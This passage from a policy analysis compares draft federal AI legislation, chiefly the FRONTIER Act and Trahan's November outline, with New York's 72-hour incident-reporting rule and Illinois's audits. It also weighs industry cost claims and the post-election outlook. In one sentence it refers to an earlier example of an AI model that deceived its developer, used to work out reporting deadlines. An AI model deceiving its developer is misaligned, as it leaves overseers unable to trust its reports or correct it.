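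The outline does roughly what Carson and other critics had asked for in June. Their objections help to explain why Trahan changed this clause, but the election better explains the timing. After the Democrats won the House on 3 November, she needed a Republican co-sponsor less than she had in July.

A federal floor is hard to draft because someone has to decide what "more protective" means. A state law might have a shorter deadline than the federal one but a narrower definition of an incident. If a court compared whole statutes, a state might lose its stronger clauses because of one weak one. Comparing clause by clause would preserve more state rules, but companies would have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules.

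### New York's deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's 72-hour reporting rule and Illinois's yearly audits show what each option would do in practice. The last row assumes Trahan leaves the rest of the July bill roughly as it is.

| Version | New York's 72-hour rule | Illinois's yearly audits |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Applies from January 2027 | Begin in January 2028 |
| Ten-year moratorium of 2025 | Blocked, with no federal replacement | Blocked, with no federal replacement |
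| Draft of June 2026 | Gives way for three years to a 15-day rule, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Give way for three years to audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably gives way to a 72-hour rule with an earlier start and a broader definition | Probably give way to similar yearly audits, with added assessments for the largest developers |
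| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Adds little unless New York tightens it | Survive where they are stricter |

The July bill passes Steinhauser's test for New York once the bill's reporting system is running. In the earlier example of a model that deceived its developer, New York's deadline was 23 June. If the first warning, on 1 June, already supported a reasonable belief, the federal deadline would be 4 June. New York's attorney general could still get the information by opting in to receive the reports, and could sue over violations.

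The June draft would have been worse for New York because it replaced the state's three-day deadline for reporting incidents with a 15-day one. But it let states keep their authority over deployed models, so New York might have argued that its own deadline still applied to incidents after release.

The answer is more mixed for Illinois. The July bill copies much of the Illinois audit clause, including the rules on auditors' competence and financial ties, but its yearly audit checks only whether a developer follows its framework. The Illinois audit also covers reports on new models and false statements. The bill and the Illinois law also cover different companies. A developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $900 million on AI development over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. If Section 9(b) displaced the Illinois law, that company would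 not need an audit. If the bill only set a federal minimum, Illinois could probably keep its audit for that company.

### Conflicting rules and cost

Supporters of a national standard argue that companies should not have to follow fifty different laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said such a patchwork would mean "falling behind China" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Trahan praised the July bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

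Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, made the case in more detail at a panel on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect or keep to do so, and that states might also define AI products differently. He said the costs fall hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states.

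These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve most of them, because it leaves child-safety and privacy laws to the states. The frontier laws also largely don't apply to small businesses. Those laws differ, but a company can usually obey all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports within 72 hours for New York has also met California's 15-day deadline. The industry has a stronger argument about future laws. If Governor Newsom gets his state-set safety baseline and other states write their own, a developer might face tests that it cannot combine so easily.

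In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, and Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA supplied both assumptions. If the government collected 18 cents of each extra dollar of output, raising that much tax revenue would require about $3 trillion in additional output.

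The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. By the end of that year, only California and New York had enacted frontier laws. Even if the total is right, it does not show how much Congress would save by replacing the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.

At the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy". He conceded that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, even though those risks are the subject of his own bill. He mainly objected to broad preemption and to a three-year freeze, which he called "a lifetime in AI". The freeze was in the June draft but is not in the July bill. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should match the strongest state protections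 and leave the rest to ordinary conflict rules. On this view, a strong enough federal law hardly needs a preemption clause, because states would have less reason to add to it.

### After the November elections

The elections gave Democrats at least a 259 to 173 majority in the next House and 56 of 100 Senate seats. A full national standard like the one the White House wanted now looks unlikely to pass without large concessions. A federal minimum that states could exceed has better prospects in the House but would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for it. President Trump could also veto it. If Congress cannot agree, state laws stay in force, which gives opponents of preemption an advantage.

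The Senate's separate talks could still produce a different answer. In September, Stan reported that the unpublished draft would override state AI laws. Thune and Cruz, two of its three negotiators, will lose control of the Senate floor and the Commerce Committee, respectively, in January.

More states may now pass AI laws. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments and took the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce his Utah bill next session. New laws would strengthen the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws, but they would also give more state officials a reason to resist preemption.

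At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be. Unless Congress passes it first, the FRONTIER Act will lapse on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.
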